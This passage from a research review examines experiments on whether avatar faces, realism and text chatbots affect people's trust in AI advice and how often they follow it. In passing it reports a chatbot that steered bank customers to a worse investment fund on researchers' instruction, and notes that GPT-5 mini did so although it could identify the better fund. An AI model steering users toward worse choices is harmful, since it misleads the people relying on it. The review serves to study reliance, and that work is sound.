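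The legal evidence on language models consists of ratings. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, showed people in the UK 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property, with advice from either ChatGPT or a lawyer. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. When they didn't know who had written it, they rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment found the same preference, with ratings of 7.08 and 6.82. When participants were told the source, they rated the two about equally.

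Nobody marked the answers for accuracy, so the preference could be justified, but some of the examples suggest otherwise. In one, a council had rejected a metal fence and objected to its colour, and ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence of permitted height normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A reader with no legal training would find both answers sensible, and might well prefer the one that avoided a dispute.

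These experiments are weak evidence for any claim about legal advice. Dijkstra measured agreement with wrong advice, but the advice came from software built long before language models. Schneiders and colleagues used a language model but measured only what people said they would feel confident doing. We can't tell from either study how often a tenant facing eviction would act on a chatbot's mistake.

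### How much reliance a model deserves

A client who follows 90% of an AI's advice may be trusting it too much or too little, depending on the AI and the question.

When Bean and colleagues gave the medical scenarios directly to the models, GPT-4o picked the right action 65% of the time, Command R+ 56% and Llama 3 49%. But Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99% of the time, the highest rate of the three. Someone who trusted Llama 3 because of its diagnoses would have trusted it too much on whether to call an ambulance.

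Clients who trust a model's advice are also misled less often if it replies "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to the other 20, while the second gives wrong answers to 5 and replies "I don't know" to 15. A client who believes every answer will be misled 20 times by the first and 5 times by the second.

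A company could swap one model for the other behind the same avatar, and its clients would have no reason to adjust their trust. Knowing the model's name would not be enough for them to judge its advice, since GPT-5 mini could find the better fund 99% of the time but promoted the worse one when the researchers told it to.

### The ceiling problem

If most people already follow a chatbot's advice without a face, adding one can't raise the rate much. When the bank's chatbot promoted the better fund, 90% chose it, so a face could have added at most 10 points. Among people who had invested at least 67 units, 88% chose correctly on their own and 95% did so with good advice from the neutral chatbot, which leaves 5 points. Finding no effect from adding a face to that chatbot would therefore provide almost no evidence that faces are harmless.

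About 65% of people took the worse fund when the bank's chatbot promoted it, so the other 35% could still be misled. Most people were already following the good advice, which left fewer to persuade. If a face made the chatbot more persuasive in general, it could therefore do more harm with bad advice than good with good advice.

A ceiling also makes an effect harder to detect. Suppose a face multiplies the odds of following advice by about one and a half. If 50% of people follow the advice without a face, adding one would raise the rate to about 60%, and a researcher would need about 420 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 90% follow it without a face, the rate would rise only to 93%, and the researcher would need about 1,350 people per group.

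Questionnaires have the same problem. Participants in Schneiders and colleagues' experiments rated unlabelled ChatGPT advice above 7 out of 9, which leaves little room for a friendly avatar to raise the rating.

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues left far more room for a face to make people follow more advice, since participants ignored about half the correct suggestions they saw. But they were already so poor at picking out the right conditions that a face could hardly have made them worse. A study of whether a face impairs judgement therefore needs questions on which people show some ability to tell good advice from bad when there is no face.

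## Experiments on how trustworthy the face seems

In most experiments on faces, participants look at an avatar, often for about a minute, and rate how trustworthy it seems. They receive no advice to accept or reject. On average, they rate realistic avatars slightly more trustworthy than cartoonish ones, but a careful experiment with virtual doctors found no significant difference.

### What the pooled experiments found

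In *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 13 experiments with a total of 2,343 participants. They scored each avatar on features such as skin detail and body proportions, then sorted the avatars into high, medium and low realism. They used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two levels even if few experiments tested them side by side. For example, experiments comparing high with medium realism and medium with low together provide evidence about how high compares with low.

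Eight of the 13 experiments measured trustworthiness. High-realism avatars scored higher than low-realism ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046, where 0.05 is the usual cut-off). Medium-realism avatars did not differ significantly from either.

Tao and colleagues also ranked the three levels of realism on a scale where 100% means certain to come first and 0% means certain to come last. For trustworthiness, high realism scored 96%, medium 30% and low 24%. These scores measure how confident we can be in the order rather than how large the differences are, so a small but consistent lead would also score close to 100%.

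Low realism ranked lowest for trust, just below medium realism. Medium realism ranked as the eeriest, as the uncanny valley would predict, but only five experiments measured eeriness and none of the differences were significant. Tao and colleagues still advise designers to avoid medium realism, which goes further than their results support. Medium-realism avatars ranked above cartoonish ones for trust in virtual reality, but below them on ordinary screens. Tao and colleagues suggest this is because people are used to seeing cartoons on phones and televisions. The ordinary-screen result is more relevant to a client on a video call.

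Realism had a clearer effect on attractiveness than on trust, so people may have trusted realistic faces more partly because they looked better. The experiments also covered very different characters, including virtual influencers and participants' own virtual doubles, so the average result may not hold for professional advisers.

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust, covering robots and other agents as well as avatars. Many found that eeriness reduced trust, while others found no effect. Several could not be used to test this because their almost-human figures did not produce an uncanny valley.

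Testing for an uncanny valley takes more than two avatars, because comparing two shows only which one people trust more, not whether trust dips somewhere between them. The strictest criteria that Alipour and colleagues cite require at least five figures, ranging from plainly artificial to fully human, and separate ratings of how human and how eerie each one looks. A looser standard accepts three figures.

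### Realistic and stylised advisers

In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag expected people to trust a stylised avatar more than a realistic one. In early 2024, they showed 491 adults in Germany a one-minute video about a gene therapy for colour blindness. The script was always the same, but the presenter was male or female and realistic or stylised. Nothing in the videos identified the presenter as AI-generated.

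The realistic avatars scored a few tenths of a point higher on five-point scales of expertise, integrity and benevolence. Realism accounted for about 1% of the variation in expertise ratings, 3% for integrity and 4% for benevolence. The smaller effect on expertise is mildly reassuring if competence wins more trust than warmth does, as the experiments with text chatbots suggest.

Gender affected expertise ratings slightly more than realism did. Of the four presenters, the stylised man scored highest, at 3.91 out of 5, and the stylised woman lowest, at 3.44.

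Baake and colleagues take their result as evidence against an uncanny valley. However, they tested only two levels of realism, and perhaps neither looked human enough to be uncanny. Viewers rated even the realistic avatars 2.90 out of 5 for realism, compared with 2.07 for the stylised ones. Each version also had only one video, so viewers may have been responding to smoother animation or a more attractive face. About a fifth of the participants are missing from the main analyses, apparently because they answered "don't know" to some questions. In earlier interviews, people found it hard to judge whether an avatar was sincere or fair.

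Canales, Roble and Neff came closer to a professional consultation in *The Impact of Avatar Stylization on Trust*. They asked 66 people to imagine having a lump in the kidney that might be cancer. In virtual reality, the participants interviewed three doctors and chose one for a second opinion. One doctor looked realistic, one was a caricature and one was halfway between. Each had a different actor and script, but the researchers had tested the scripts beforehand to make sure people found them equally convincing.

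Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three styles. If anything, people rated the realistic doctors slightly less benevolent, the opposite of what Baake and colleagues found. When asked to choose a doctor, 48% (32 people) picked the one in the middle style and 26% (17 people) picked each of the others. If one of the 32 had chosen differently, the preference would have missed the usual threshold for significance.

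Which doctor participants saw mattered much more. Only 15% chose the white man in his forties, and 62% ranked him last. When asked why they had chosen their favourite, 44 participants mentioned qualifications or competence, and only three mentioned features of the avatar. Yet other people who heard only the voice recordings rated the three doctors about equally. The doctors' appearance therefore seems to have influenced participants, who attributed their preference to what they heard.

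An avatar can seem competent without looking human. In *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?*, Zhang, Wang and Peng (2026) had 42 Chinese university students discuss stress and coping with three virtual doctors: a woman, a cat, and a ball with eyes and hands. GPT-4 generated the replies for all three under the same instructions. The students rated the cat most competent, at 3.41 out of 5, followed by the woman at 3.06 and the ball at 2.84. The cat also scored highest on the other five measures, including emotional resonance and satisfaction.

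The students probably enjoyed talking to the cat and so rated it higher on everything, including competence, since a cat's face gives no sign of medical training. The woman was a weak comparison, because she scored only 2.87 out of 5 for human-likeness and the students preferred the cat's appearance. Zhang and colleagues also measured perceived competence, not trust itself. People discussing their stress may want comfort more than expertise, so the cat might appeal less to someone with a tax question.

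### Against a voice and against a real person

In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ten people with psychology training played a distressed first-year student. Each talked to an AI supporter twice by voice alone and twice with a virtual human on screen. Average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for voice alone and 7.05 with the virtual human.

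That difference means little with ten participants, because a single person who rated the virtual human four or five points lower in both conversations would be enough to produce it. The two versions also ran on different products, ChatGPT's voice mode and a virtual human from the company Soul Machines, so the face was not the only difference between them.

The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant said that a friendly face made it easier to talk, while another was distressed when the virtual human looked negative. A third liked voice alone because it let them imagine someone they trusted. If a company adds a face, callers can no longer do that, and some will not like the face it picks.

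*Photorealistic avatars can help to improve treatment outcome expectations* (Bauermann and Rief, 2026) compared a real therapist with a photorealistic avatar of her. The researchers asked 484 people, none of them in therapy, to imagine being depressed and watch two short videos. In the first, the therapist expressed sympathy, and in the second she explained that current treatments help most people. Each video showed either the real therapist or her avatar, and participants were told beforehand which one they would see.

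After the first video, people rated the human's empathy at about 5.0 out of 7 and the avatar's at 4.2. They also rated the "working alliance", which is how well therapist and client work together, on a scale from 12 to 60. Average ratings for the four groups were as follows:

| First video | Second video | Alliance after first video | Alliance after second video | Warmth (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
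| Human | Human | 44.7 | 45.2 | 3.96 |
| Human | Avatar | 45.5 | 41.5 | 3.27 |
| Avatar | Human | 40.1 | 42.6 | 3.84 |
| Avatar | Avatar | 41.1 | 41.5 | 3.53 |

Alliance ratings fell by four points among people who saw the human first and then the avatar, perhaps because seeing the real therapist made the avatar's flaws more noticeable. The avatar repeated its hand movements, and its facial expressions did not match its words, so we can't tell whether people disliked avatars in general or only this clumsy one. Alliance is also a slightly odd measure here, because it rates how well two people work together, and participants had only watched someone talk for about a minute.

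Bauermann and Rief report that the human and the avatar seemed equally warm after the first video. However, average warmth ratings were higher in both groups that saw the human last than in both groups that saw the avatar last, whichever they had seen first. We would expect this pattern if participants had rated warmth after the second video, in which case the avatar did seem colder.

Some viewers were unsure whether they were watching a human or an AI. One had read that the second video would show a human but thought the therapist still seemed a bit like an AI. Once people know that lifelike avatars exist, they may start to doubt real professionals on video too.

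### Faces that people already know

The highest trust ratings come from patients who already knew the doctor. Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, made an avatar of a plastic surgeon at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, and tested it with 30 of the surgeon's patients. The patients asked questions aloud about recovering from surgery, and the software chose a recorded video reply for each. All 30 agreed that the avatar was trustworthy, rating it 4.6 out of 5 on average, and none found it eerie. They knew it was an AI replica, and some remarked on small glitches in the face or said the voice didn't sound like their surgeon.

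The pilot had no control group, so patients might have rated the same answers just as highly in a leaflet or from a stranger's face. Being in a famous hospital and receiving $100 for taking part may also have raised their ratings. Haider and colleagues suggest that the avatar did not seem uncanny because patients knew the surgeon. This is plausible, but they did not test an avatar of anyone else.

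An unfamiliar hospital avatar scored lower in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (Boumans, Cramer and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 165 people in the Netherlands, the UK and the US watched videos of someone consulting an avatar in a Dutch hospital uniform. They gave it an average trust rating of 3.9 out of 6 when they imagined being a patient having hip surgery, and 4.3 when they imagined being the relative of a patient with delirium. Those ratings equal 65 and 72 out of 100, compared with 90 for the surgeon's avatar. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference, but the questionnaires also differed, and people asked the surgeon's avatar about their own recovery rather than watching a stranger ask about theirs.

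A celebrity's face is familiar, but it isn't evidence of relevant skill. For *Celebrity at Your Service*, Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2023) created a digital double of the actor Hugh Jackman and presented it as a customer service agent. Users who saw the agent as more of a celebrity also rated its ability, benevolence and integrity more highly. Jackman's fans may account for part of that link. In *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (2026), the same team notes that a digital twin does not improve the abilities of the AI or person behind it. Any extra confidence in the agent's ability was therefore a response to the face.

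### Why the results disagree

One reason is that researchers use "realistic" for avatars of very different quality. Tao and colleagues' search covered ten years of computer graphics, and an avatar that looked impressive at the start might look crude by the end. Even one company's software has improved quickly. Baake and colleagues made their avatars with the video generator HeyGen for a survey in early 2024, and viewers did not find them very realistic. Bauermann and Rief used HeyGen for a study that ran in 2025, and some of their viewers could not tell the avatar from the therapist.

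The avatars in a study may be older than its publication date suggests. Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, but their students had talked to the virtual doctors two years earlier. If an uncanny valley exists, some older avatars may fall into it while newer ones get past it, and averaging their results would hide both effects. Not all of the newest avatars pass for real. *What Makes a Virtual Celebrity Agent Trustworthy in VR* (2026) reports significant differences between cutting-edge 3D models and real video. None of these rating studies tested Griffin, the live avatar that nearly half of callers took for a human.

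Movement can also reverse a first impression. Canales and colleagues followed up their experiment by showing some people still pictures of the doctors and others silent video clips. In the pictures, the realistic white doctor seemed more trustworthy than the realistic South Asian one. In the clips, the white doctor came last overall, as he had in virtual reality. Something about the actor's body language, or how well the software reproduced it, seems to have made people trust him less. That is a problem for much of this research, because most of the studies that Alipour and colleagues reviewed used still images or imagined scenarios.

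What people want from the adviser may also matter. Canales and colleagues cite an experiment by Ring and others in which people found cartoon proportions friendlier but realistic ones more appropriate for medicine. A cat character might therefore be better suited to a chat about stress than to a consultation about cancer.

Small samples explain some of the disagreement, but recruiting more people would not resolve all of it. Baake and colleagues had 491 participants but only four videos. With 5,000 participants, they would have known more precisely how people felt about those four presenters, but to learn much more about realistic faces in general, they would have needed many different faces at each level of realism.

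### When is a rating too high?

None of these experiments varied whether the advice was right, so none can show whether people trusted an avatar too much. The surgeon's avatar received nearly perfect ratings, but the surgical team had approved every recorded answer, so the patients had good reason to trust what it told them. Haider and colleagues call for experiments in which a physician's avatar gives inaccurate information.

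A trust rating also cannot be converted into a level of accuracy. People who rate an adviser 4 out of 5 are not estimating how often it will be right, so 4 is not the correct rating for an adviser that is right 80% of the time.

If two groups hear the same words from different faces and trust them to different degrees, at least one group's trust doesn't match the adviser's accuracy, but it may be the group that trusts less. The script in Baake and colleagues' videos described real research, so viewers who doubted the stylised woman may have been too suspicious, while those who believed the realistic man may have trusted him about the right amount. Even Jackman's double may have raised users' confidence from too low to about right.

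Tao and colleagues nevertheless recommend realistic, professional-looking avatars for high-risk uses, partly to increase trust. Whether that would help clients depends on how accurate the AI is.

People may not act on their trust ratings. Participants in Canales and colleagues' experiment favoured doctors in the middle style, although they had not rated them as significantly more trustworthy. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in a more human-like adviser, but their trust in its advice during the task depended mainly on how good the advice was.

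## Experiments on whether people follow advice from a face

Trust matters only if it affects what people do with the advice. In several experiments, researchers asked people whether they would follow an avatar's advice or how risky following it would be, or recorded what people chose afterwards. People were usually about as willing to follow a realistic avatar as a human in a photo or video. In the one experiment that compared speaking avatars with a text chatbot, the avatars changed people's choices more, but these were stylised still images with a voice. None of these experiments varied whether the advice was right, so they can't show whether a face increases over-reliance.

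### Dental instructions from a person, a lifelike avatar and a cartoon

In December 2023, Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz asked 650 US adults to imagine having dental implant surgery (*Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*). Each participant watched a video in which a real woman, a near-photorealistic avatar or an animated avatar gave the same aftercare instructions. Some of those who saw an avatar learned beforehand that AI had generated the video. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to follow the instructions and to return to the same dentist, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

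| Speaker | Would follow the instructions | Would return to the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Real woman | 6.52 | 6.48 |
| Realistic avatar, not disclosed | 6.53 | 6.32 |
| Realistic avatar, disclosed as AI | 6.36 | 6.17 |
| Animated avatar, not disclosed | 6.27 | 5.97 |
| Animated avatar, disclosed as AI | 6.42 | 6.16 |

When nobody mentioned AI, people were as willing to follow advice from the realistic avatar as from the real woman, but significantly less willing to follow advice from the animated avatar. When people were told the avatars were AI, neither avatar differed significantly from the real woman on this measure.

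The averages are too close together to show that a realistic avatar makes people more likely to follow advice, or that disclosing the use of AI makes them more likely to follow an animated avatar's advice. The two animated groups differ by only about 0.16 points, which could easily be chance. Averaged across the disclosed and undisclosed versions, the realistic avatar scores 6.45 and the animated one 6.35, a difference that could also be chance. Among people who knew that AI had made the video, the animated avatar scored slightly higher.

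Any advantage of realism therefore appeared only among viewers who had no warning about AI. Some of them may have taken the realistic avatar for a real person, in which case we would expect its scores to match a real person's. The animated avatar could not pass for a person, and viewers may have wondered why a dentist would use a cartoon.

Disclosure had a clearer effect on people's willingness to return to the dentist. Whichever avatar they saw, people who knew they were watching an AI were about 0.3 points less willing to return than those who saw the real woman. That seems reasonable, since a dentist who leaves aftercare instructions to an AI may seem less attentive, even if the instructions are just as useful.

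The ratings also left little room for a face to increase compliance. The real woman scored 6.52 out of 7, presumably because most people expect to follow a dentist's instructions after surgery. Viewers understood the instructions about equally well in every group, but the quiz was easy, and those who saw the real woman averaged 4.69 out of 5.

In a second experiment with 256 people, Benadof and colleagues compared a male and a female realistic avatar. Women were more willing to follow advice from the male avatar (6.69) than from the female one (6.37), while men showed no significant preference. The difference among women is slightly larger than the one between the real woman and the undisclosed cartoon, so the choice of face may matter as much as its realism. But the male avatar wore a jacket and the female avatar a blouse, so clothing may explain part of the difference.

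### Lower trust, but the same intention

If people follow advice because they trust the adviser, fewer should follow it when it comes from an avatar they trust less. Sartore and Signori tested this with 338 women aged 40 to 80 in *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*. The women read a recommendation to have a mammogram or to start psychotherapy. It came from either a human professional or a realistic avatar of the same person, clearly identified as an AI assistant.

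The women trusted the avatar less than the human, rating it 5.08 out of 7 against 5.73. They also thought its message was less accurate (5.25 against 5.64), although the wording was the same. Yet their intention to act on the message was about the same, averaging 4.82 for the avatar and 4.72 for the human, a difference well within chance.

Sartore and Signori suggest that the women cared so much about their health that they concentrated on the message and paid less attention to who delivered it. That fits the elaboration likelihood model, but the experiment did not measure how much the women cared about either topic, and it had no low-stakes topic for comparison.

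A simpler possibility is that one more recommendation changes very little, because a woman's plans for a mammogram depend on her age, when she last had one and what her own doctor says. Everyone in the experiment received a recommendation, so we can't tell whether the avatar and the human were equally persuasive or neither had any effect.

The equal averages may also hide two opposite effects. The difference in intention between the avatar and the human varied significantly with the topic, so "no effect of the avatar" is too simple a summary. Working back from the published statistics suggests that the avatar scored about 0.4 points higher than the human on one topic and about 0.3 points lower on the other. Neither difference is large enough to be reliable alone, and the paper does not give the averages for each topic, so it is unclear which topic favored the avatar.

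According to the paper's text, the women found the avatar eerier than the human, but the average eeriness scores were 4.38 for the avatar and 5.25 for the human. The text and the averages can both be correct only if a higher score means less eerie, and the paper doesn't state whether it does.

In another version of the abstract, Sartore and Signori describe a sample of 373 women aged 40 to 74 and say that they used stock photographs for the human professionals. The women therefore probably compared still pictures, one captioned with a doctor's name and title and the other with the name of an AI assistant. Much of the lost trust could have come from the caption, and the experiment is of little use for predicting how people would respond to an avatar that talks and nods.

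### An avatar that people were less willing to follow

Wang, Wu and Ni (2026), in *The detachment of responsibility*, used moving faces and got a different result. They filmed a man encouraging viewers to get screened for pancreatic cancer and made a lifelike avatar of him. He appeared either as an oncologist in a white coat or as a video blogger in casual clothes. Among the 211 Chinese participants in the analysis, intention to get screened averaged 5.80 out of 7 after the man's video and 5.44 after the avatar's.

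Sartore and Signori attribute the difference between the two experiments to disclosure. They argue that people can accept a speaker who is openly artificial but feel vaguely uneasy when this is concealed. This explanation fits poorly, because Wang and colleagues labelled their avatar videos as AI-generated and excluded anyone who could not say afterwards whether the speaker was a human or an avatar.

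The choice of cancer may matter more. Most women over 40 have heard plenty about mammograms, but few people have firm views on pancreatic cancer, which is partly why Wang and colleagues chose it. Their participants rated their familiarity with the disease at 3.1 out of 7. A speaker may have more influence when people know little about the subject. The experiments also took place in different countries, and one used video, so we can't be sure which difference mattered.

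Wang and colleagues think the avatar was less persuasive because people doubt it can take responsibility for what it tells them. They asked participants how responsible the speaker was for the accuracy and consequences of the information. The avatar scored lower than the human, and people who gave lower scores were less inclined to get screened. The drop in perceived responsibility was nearly three times as large for the oncologist as for the blogger. Trustworthiness ratings did not significantly explain the lower intention to get screened.

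This raises the possibility, which theories of credibility miss, that a white coat makes an avatar look more expert while also reminding people that a real doctor would have to answer for a mistake. But people rated responsibility and stated their intentions in the same questionnaire, so the ratings may not have caused the intentions. Wang and colleagues also dropped 75 of their 286 participants for failing checks or finishing unusually quickly or slowly. Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less alike.

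It is also doubtful whether higher intention was the better outcome here. In 2019, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against screening for pancreatic cancer in adults without symptoms. The participants were 32 years old on average, and about 69% had no family history of any cancer. If the task force's advice is right for most of them, they may have been better off with the avatar because it was less persuasive. Researchers can easily miss this if they count every increase in compliance as a success.

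### Bedside manner and realism

An older experiment suggests that how an adviser behaves can matter much more than whether the adviser is real or animated. In *The doctor's digital double*, Dai and MacDorman (2018) had 738 US students play a patient whose blood test suggested diabetes. The doctor on screen was either a filmed actor or a computer-animated copy of him with the same voice. The students chose their replies from a written list.

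Dai and MacDorman expected flaws in the animation to make the doctor eerie and less persuasive. Instead, students were slightly more willing to follow the animated doctor's advice than the actor's, by 0.08 on a scale from -1 to 1. They also enjoyed the animated consultation a little more. They did not find the animated doctor any eerier than the actor, so the experiment couldn't test whether eeriness puts people off following advice.

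Bedside manner had a far larger effect, of 0.45 on the same scale. Both doctors gave the same medical explanations, but the kind one encouraged the patient and offered support, while the rude one rolled his eyes and joked at the patient's expense. The rude doctor is an extreme comparison. An ordinary chatbot is already polite, so adding a pleasant face should make much less difference.

The students' judgements of competence are more troubling, because the doctor's manners affected them more than news about his professional record did. At the end of the consultation, some students learned that a patient was suing the doctor for malpractice, and others learned that the doctor had won a professional fellowship. This news changed their willingness to follow his advice by only 0.07. Among the 222 students who also rated his competence, good manners raised the rating by 0.38 compared with the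 alternative, and the fellowship raised it by 0.11 compared with the lawsuit.

A lawsuit is better evidence of a doctor's incompetence than a tasteless joke, though it isn't proof. If clients judge avatars as people judge doctors, an avatar's manner, which a company can script quickly, will affect them more than its record.

### Matching a human is not beating a text chatbot

All the experiments so far compared an avatar with a human. This can help a clinic decide whether to replace a filmed nurse with an avatar, which is cheaper to update. It does not show that the avatar's face made anyone more willing to follow the advice, because none of the experiments gave the same advice without a face. Benadof and colleagues' participants might also have rated their willingness to follow the same advice on a printed sheet at 6.5.

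Human advisers are not necessarily more persuasive than text. Greubel and colleagues found that a text chatbot influenced people's choice of fund more than paid human advisers did. An avatar that is as persuasive as a human could therefore be more or less persuasive than the same AI in text. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people follow an avatar and 60 out of 100 follow a human. If 70 would have followed the same AI in text, the face has reduced compliance by 10 people. If only 50 would have, it has increased compliance by 10.

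The human advisers in these experiments appeared only in a photograph or recorded video and could not examine anyone. A live avatar that is as persuasive as a recorded doctor may still be much less persuasive than a doctor in the room.

### A photograph beside financial advice

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) asked 1,256 people, nearly all in the US, to consult a chatbot about investing their savings. The chatbot had either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, and either the name David or a code such as "bot#156". It wrote in either a friendly, human style or a mechanical one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the eight combinations.

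None of these features significantly changed people's trust in the chatbot's competence or their emotional trust in it. The photo raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by only 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the friendly style raised them by 0.3. The name made no difference.

The paper's main conclusion nevertheless sounds like a warning about human-like design. Reani and colleagues report that human-likeness indirectly lowers the perceived risk of following the advice by increasing trust. They based this on mediation analysis, which divides the link between two things into steps. People who found the chatbot more human trusted its competence more, and those who trusted its competence more saw less risk in its recommendation.

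The mediation analysis starts from how human each participant thought the chatbot was, which varied widely even among people who saw the same version. Only the chatbot's features were randomly assigned. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI may rate a chatbot as human-like, competent and safe without any of those opinions causing the others. Randomly assigning the features can't remove that problem, and Reani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not establish cause and effect.

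Each extra point of human-likeness was associated with 0.22 points more trust in the chatbot's competence, and each extra point of that trust was associated with 0.32 points less perceived risk. The photo added 0.2 points of human-likeness, so even if every step were causal, it would have lowered perceived risk through this path by only about 0.014 points on a seven-point scale (0.2 × 0.22 × 0.32).

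The word "indirectly" also covers a good deal. Taken overall, people who found the chatbot more human saw slightly more risk in its advice. The pattern depended on how much they said they knew about finance:

| Change in perceived risk per extra point of human-likeness | Low financial knowledge | High financial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Through trust in the chatbot's competence | -0.09 | -0.06 |
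| Directly | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.16 |

Among people with high knowledge, a more human-like chatbot was associated with more perceived risk, because the direct link outweighed the link through trust. Among those with low knowledge, it was associated with at most slightly less perceived risk. If a human-like adviser reassures anyone too much, it is probably the people least able to check its advice. But participants rated their own knowledge, so the "high knowledge" group may include people who were merely confident.

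Perceived risk also doesn't directly measure reliance. Participants had no money to invest, and people sometimes buy investments they think are risky. We can't call lower perceived risk a mistake without knowing how risky the investment was.

### Speaking avatars against a text chatbot

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports the closest test of what happens when a company gives its chatbot a face. In this shopping experiment, 576 US adults chose between two versions of each of four products (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit), one with less packaging than the other. Most participants then talked with an AI about sustainability for at least five minutes before choosing again.

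One group typed to a text chatbot, and another spoke with an avatar of an unnamed woman. The chatbot and this avatar had parallel instructions and the same facts about packaging. Three more groups each spoke with a different avatar, which depicted a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg or the actor Emma Watson. A control group had no conversation.

The control group picked 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, perhaps because they had guessed what the researchers were studying. The text chatbot did no better than no conversation, after adjusting for people's first choices and personal characteristics. The unnamed woman led people to pick about 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four than the text chatbot did, though the true difference could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.7.

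That is evidence that a speaking avatar can influence people more than text, but it is weak evidence about realistic faces. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn used still pictures, which they stylised to avoid the uncanny valley. The avatar groups also heard a voice and spoke their replies, as in Krajcovic and colleagues' survey experiment, so the face may not explain the difference.

The whale did as well as the human avatars, with no significant difference among the four, so a human face was evidently not necessary. The voice may have accounted for most of the effect. But the whale also took a different approach, describing what was happening to its Arctic home, and that may have made up for not looking human.

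Participants rated the unnamed woman and the text chatbot equally credible, at 4.69 out of 7, so a questionnaire about credibility would not have detected the effect on their choices. Sartore and Signori, by contrast, found a clear difference in trust but none in intention. Neither result fits the idea that people follow an adviser with a face because the face makes the adviser more credible.

People may pay more attention to a spoken conversation, or remember more of it when they choose. They may also want to please someone they have just talked to, as the theory that people treat computers socially would predict. Nobody bought anything in this experiment, so people could please the avatar without spending money. The avatars did not make people significantly more willing to donate part of their bonus to a climate cause or to share information about the climate.

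The effect may not last either. About half the participants returned roughly two months later, and some had talked with their AI again in the meantime. By then, only the whale's group chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group. People who had spoken with the unnamed woman no longer did. But each group had only about 50 people left, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

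Other comparisons have been less favourable to avatars. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite *Future You*, in which people talked with an AI version of their future selves. The text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects. They also cite a virtual-reality experiment in which a visible agent increased the feeling of presence but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks.

Choosing soap is also easier than judging professional advice, because anyone can see which bottle has less packaging. A client who can't check the advice may be swayed more by a voice and a face, or she may be more cautious because a mistake could have much worse consequences.

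### From intention to action

Most of these participants were imagining their situation. They had no dental implant or abnormal blood test, and they knew that nothing would happen if they changed their minds. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, which summarizes a meta-analysis, distinguishes people who evaluate advice as bystanders from people who have to decide whether to follow it. Someone who imagines a dental operation and rates a video is close to a bystander, even when the question is about a decision.

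In Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's experiment, people who had intended to save water or energy, eat less meat or buy refillable products were more likely to report doing so two months later. After adjustment for earlier habits, people who scored one point higher on intention scored roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points higher on the later report. But participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have wanted to seem consistent with their earlier intentions.

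A small difference in intention could therefore lead to almost no difference in behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that their avatar lowered screening intention by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, but they did not check whether anyone booked an appointment. People with equal intentions may also behave differently. Two patients may both rate their chance of following a dentist's instructions at 6.5 out of 7, but only one may still be following them a week later.

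## Experiments in which the advice could be wrong

Several experiments have varied how human an adviser looked or sounded while making some of its advice wrong. In most of them, people followed the advice about as often from the human-like version as from the plain one. But people followed a lot of bad advice from both versions, and most of the studies were too small, or their faces too crude, to rule out a harmful effect. No known experiment has used a live photorealistic avatar to give professional advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

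### A doctor's picture beside the advice

Two medical experiments used the simplest kind of face, a still picture of a doctor, and had opposite results. In the earlier one, *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012), younger and older adults made decisions about diabetes with help from a computerised aid. The aid was right 67% of the time, according to *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues, 2022). People trusted the aid more and followed its advice more often when the screen included the doctor's picture.

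A third of that advice was wrong, so when people followed it more often, some of the increase was probably over-reliance. If the picture made them accept advice regardless of its quality, about two of every three extra recommendations they followed would have been right. That would have helped someone who knew little about diabetes but hurt someone who could already answer more than two-thirds of the questions correctly.

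Kopka and colleagues borrowed the idea for a trial with 494 US adults who had no medical training. Each participant read about a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes and decided whether he needed professional care. A mock symptom-checker app then contradicted every participant's decision, and they decided again. The app showed a photo of a young male doctor, an icon representing AI or a plain company logo.

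Overall, 77.7% of people switched to the app's advice, including 19 of the 34 who had been completely certain of their first answer. The odds of following the advice were 1.12 times as high with the doctor's photo as with the logo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI icon made no detectable difference either.

The 95% interval around that 1.12 is wide, running from 0.66 to 1.90. If 78% of people follow the advice beside a logo, the photo would reduce this to about 70% at the low end of the interval and raise it to about 87% at the high end. At the high end, about two in five of the people who would otherwise have rejected the advice would follow it. Kopka and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect a difference in trust ratings, so their test of whether people followed the advice was weaker than their test of trust.

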